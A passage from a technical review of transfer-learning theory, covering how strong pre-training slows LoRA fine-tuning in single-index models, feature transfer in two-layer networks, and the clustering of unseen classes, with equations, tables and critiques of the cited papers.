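The theories above assume that training finds the best adapter. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, calculate how long training takes to find it. They use a single-index model without label noise, in which the label is a function φ of w*·x, where x is the feature vector and w* is an unknown unit vector. The frozen weights are sw*, where s, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of pre-training. The adapter is uv, where u is a number and v is a unit vector. Stochastic gradient descent trains u and v on the squared error, using fresh examples at every step.

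As in LoRA, u starts near zero and v starts in a random direction, so the cosine c between v and w* starts at about 1/√p. If φ is linear, small steps give

du/dt = (1 − s)c − u and dc/dt = (1 − s)u(1 − c²)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Each quantity can grow only because the other is nonzero, and 1 − s sets the strength of this coupling. While both are small, they grow at the rate

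r = ( √(1 + 4(1 − s)²) − 1 ) / 2

The time to grow from 1/√p to a substantial size is about (log p)/(2r). The table gives this escape time for p = 1000.

| Pre-training strength s | Squared error before fine-tuning | Escape time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 17 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 349 |

If u and c both start at 1/√1000, solving the equations numerically shows that the weakly pre-trained model (s = 0.1) reaches an error of 0.01 at about t = 10. The strongly pre-trained model (s = 0.9) starts at 0.01 but hardly improves until about t = 350, so the weakly pre-trained model overtakes it. Both eventually reach zero error, so in the linear case strong pre-training slows learning but does not reduce final accuracy.

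The adapter escapes slowly because there is little left to learn. With a linear φ, the frozen weights affect training only through their distance from w*, which replaces 1 − s in the equations. If the frozen weights also have an unrelated component, this distance is larger and the adapter escapes sooner. For s = 0.9 and an unrelated component of length 0.1, the escape time falls from 349 to 176. Nwemadji and colleagues argue in an appendix that such a component makes no difference because the adapter stays perpendicular to it. In the linear case, however, the adapter learns to cancel it.

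For other functions and losses, the effect of pre-training varies:

- With the smooth functions erf and sigmoid, the escape time also increases with s. With ReLU, it falls slightly until s is about 0.2 and then increases.
- With the cubic function z³ − 3z, training gets stuck near s = 0.32. A small change in the adapter has two effects on the loss there, through the length of the weights and through their alignment with w*, and these cancel. Nwemadji and colleagues prove that at least one such point exists for every Hermite polynomial of odd degree 3 or higher. (Hermite polynomials are a standard family that includes this cubic.)
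- Training on squared labels first and then switching back to the original ones removes these points. In a simulation of the cubic case at s = 0.325, c was still about 0.04 after 250,000 epochs of ordinary training. With squared labels first, the adapter had escaped by 20,000 epochs.
- With a linear function and a loss that rewards only the product of prediction and label, s drops out of the equations, so pre-training does not slow the adapter. But this loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so it cannot find their correct length.

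Nwemadji and colleagues also trained small vision transformers on one image dataset, saved checkpoints during training, and adapted each checkpoint to a second dataset with LoRA.

| Source → target | Checkpoint | Source accuracy | Target accuracy after 100 epochs of LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters → clothing | 2 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Handwritten letters → clothing | 5 | 91.1% | 80.2% |
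| Handwritten letters → clothing | 100 | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Photographs → house numbers | 50 | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| Photographs → house numbers | 100 | 75.3% | 37.5% |
| Photographs → house numbers | 200 | 76.0% | 35.6% |

In both pairs, the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy had the lowest target accuracy. This is evidence that longer pre-training can hurt LoRA, but only weak evidence for the theory's mechanism. The single-index model predicts that a strongly pre-trained network starts close to the target solution and improves slowly. In the experiments, the tasks differ, and the later checkpoints may have features that are more specialised to the source. All checkpoints in a comparison also used the same fine-tuning learning rate, so tuning it separately for each one might narrow the gap.

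The slowdown does not contradict the mixture theory, which gives the minimiser of the training loss directly and does not model how long training takes to reach it. In both theories, fine-tuning can improve only slightly on a source that is nearly perfect.

### Transfer through learned features

In the models so far, the old classifier stays in place and fine-tuning adds something to it. A network can also transfer features: it keeps its early layers and trains a new last layer on the target task. The simplest case in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* is a two-layer linear network, with noiseless regression labels in both tasks. Pre-training on unlimited source data stretches the features along the source task's weight vector. The size of the stretch, χ, increases with the strength of feature learning. If someone then fits a new last layer to n target examples,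 with n below p, the test loss formula simplifies to

(1 − n/p) · [ 1 − ρ²( 1 − 1/(1 + χn/p)² ) ]

where ρ is the cosine between the two tasks' true weight vectors. Without pre-training the loss is 1 − n/p, so pre-training helps whenever ρ is not zero. For n = p/2 and χ = 4, the loss is 0.50 without pre-training, 0.28 at ρ = 0.7 and 0.14 at ρ = 0.9.

The loss depends on ρ², so an opposed source helps as much as an aligned one, as in the mixture model at the best source weight. Ordinary fine-tuning can hurt in the mixture model because it adds the old classifier with a fixed sign and size. Stretched features only make one direction easier to use, and training on the target data sets the sign and size of the new last layer's weight along that direction.

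With limited source data, the features stretch along a noisy estimate of the source vector. The paper describes the result with three coefficients, for the signal, the noise and the crosstalk between them, and concludes that large crosstalk can make pre-training harmful. In this linear model, however, gradient descent preserves a balance between the two layers, which constrains the coefficients and allows only one stretched direction. The formula above still holds, with ρ as the cosine between that direction and the target vector, and the loss never exceeds 1 − n/p.

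Pre-training can still hurt if feature learning is so strong that it leaves only one direction in the features. The loss is then 1 − ρ² for any number of target examples n. At ρ = 0.7, this is worse than training from scratch once n exceeds 0.49p. With N source examples and N below p, ρ² equals N/p times the squared cosine between the true vectors, assuming that the noise in the features is unrelated to the target. We found the same product of source quality and relatedness for the mixture.

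In nonlinear networks, tasks can also be related in a way that the mixture model does not capture. In one experiment, the source label was a linear function of the input along one direction, and the target label was the square of that function. Pre-training lowered the target loss even though the two labels were uncorrelated. In another, the source label was a degree-5 polynomial along one direction and the target label was a degree-2 polynomial along a second direction, with a cosine of 0.8 between the two. Pre-training gave no benefit despite the similar directions, probably because the network had learned complicated features that the simpler task did not need.

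### Classes the network has never seen

Another test of features is whether examples of new classes form separate clusters without further training. In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse this for a two-layer network whose first layer takes one gradient step on a squared loss, as the number of examples, input dimension and number of neurons grow in proportion.

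With two training classes, the gradient step adds a nearly rank-one matrix to the first layer, built from s̄, the average of the signed training points. The features of a new input x are approximately the network's random initial features plus nonlinear functions of s̄·x. If x is perpendicular to s̄, training has almost no effect on its features, and the network distinguishes such inputs no better than it did at initialisation.

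For an unseen class with mean ν, the important quantity is therefore s̄·ν. The fine-tuning formula for the mixture contains the same inner product, c, when the source classifier is an average. Yoo and colleagues derive two measures of clustering as polynomials in s̄·ν:

- Cohesion is the inner product between the average features of two independent samples from the same class. It increases with the size of s̄·ν.
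- Separability is minus the inner product between the average features of two different classes. It increases with the size of s̄·ν if the classes lie on opposite sides of the old decision boundary, and decreases if they lie on the same side.

These trends come from evaluating the polynomials numerically, and Yoo and colleagues have not proved them. Cohesion is also an imperfect measure because it is the squared length of a class's average feature vector, which can grow even if the examples do not move closer together. Recall@1, the fraction of examples whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, is a more direct test. In simulations, it increased with the size of s̄·ν for two classes on opposite sides of the boundary and tended to decrease for two classes on the same side.

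The two-class mixture theory leaves out the second trend. In that theory, the target labels identify the direction that separates the new classes, and fine-tuning can add it. Without labels or further training, two new classes that the old classifier treats as similar stay close together, no matter how closely both resemble the training data.

Yoo and colleagues also trained standard image networks on photographs of cars, birds, products or clothing, and tested them on new classes from all four domains. In 29 of 32 experiments, clustering was better when the training and test classes came from the same domain. Adding every class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave no clear advantage over adding only the classes related to the test domain. To test the effect of overlap, they removed unseen classes that the network assigned to the same training class. On average, this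 raised recall@1 by 2.3 percentage points more than removing the same number of classes at random, and it did better in 83% of comparisons.
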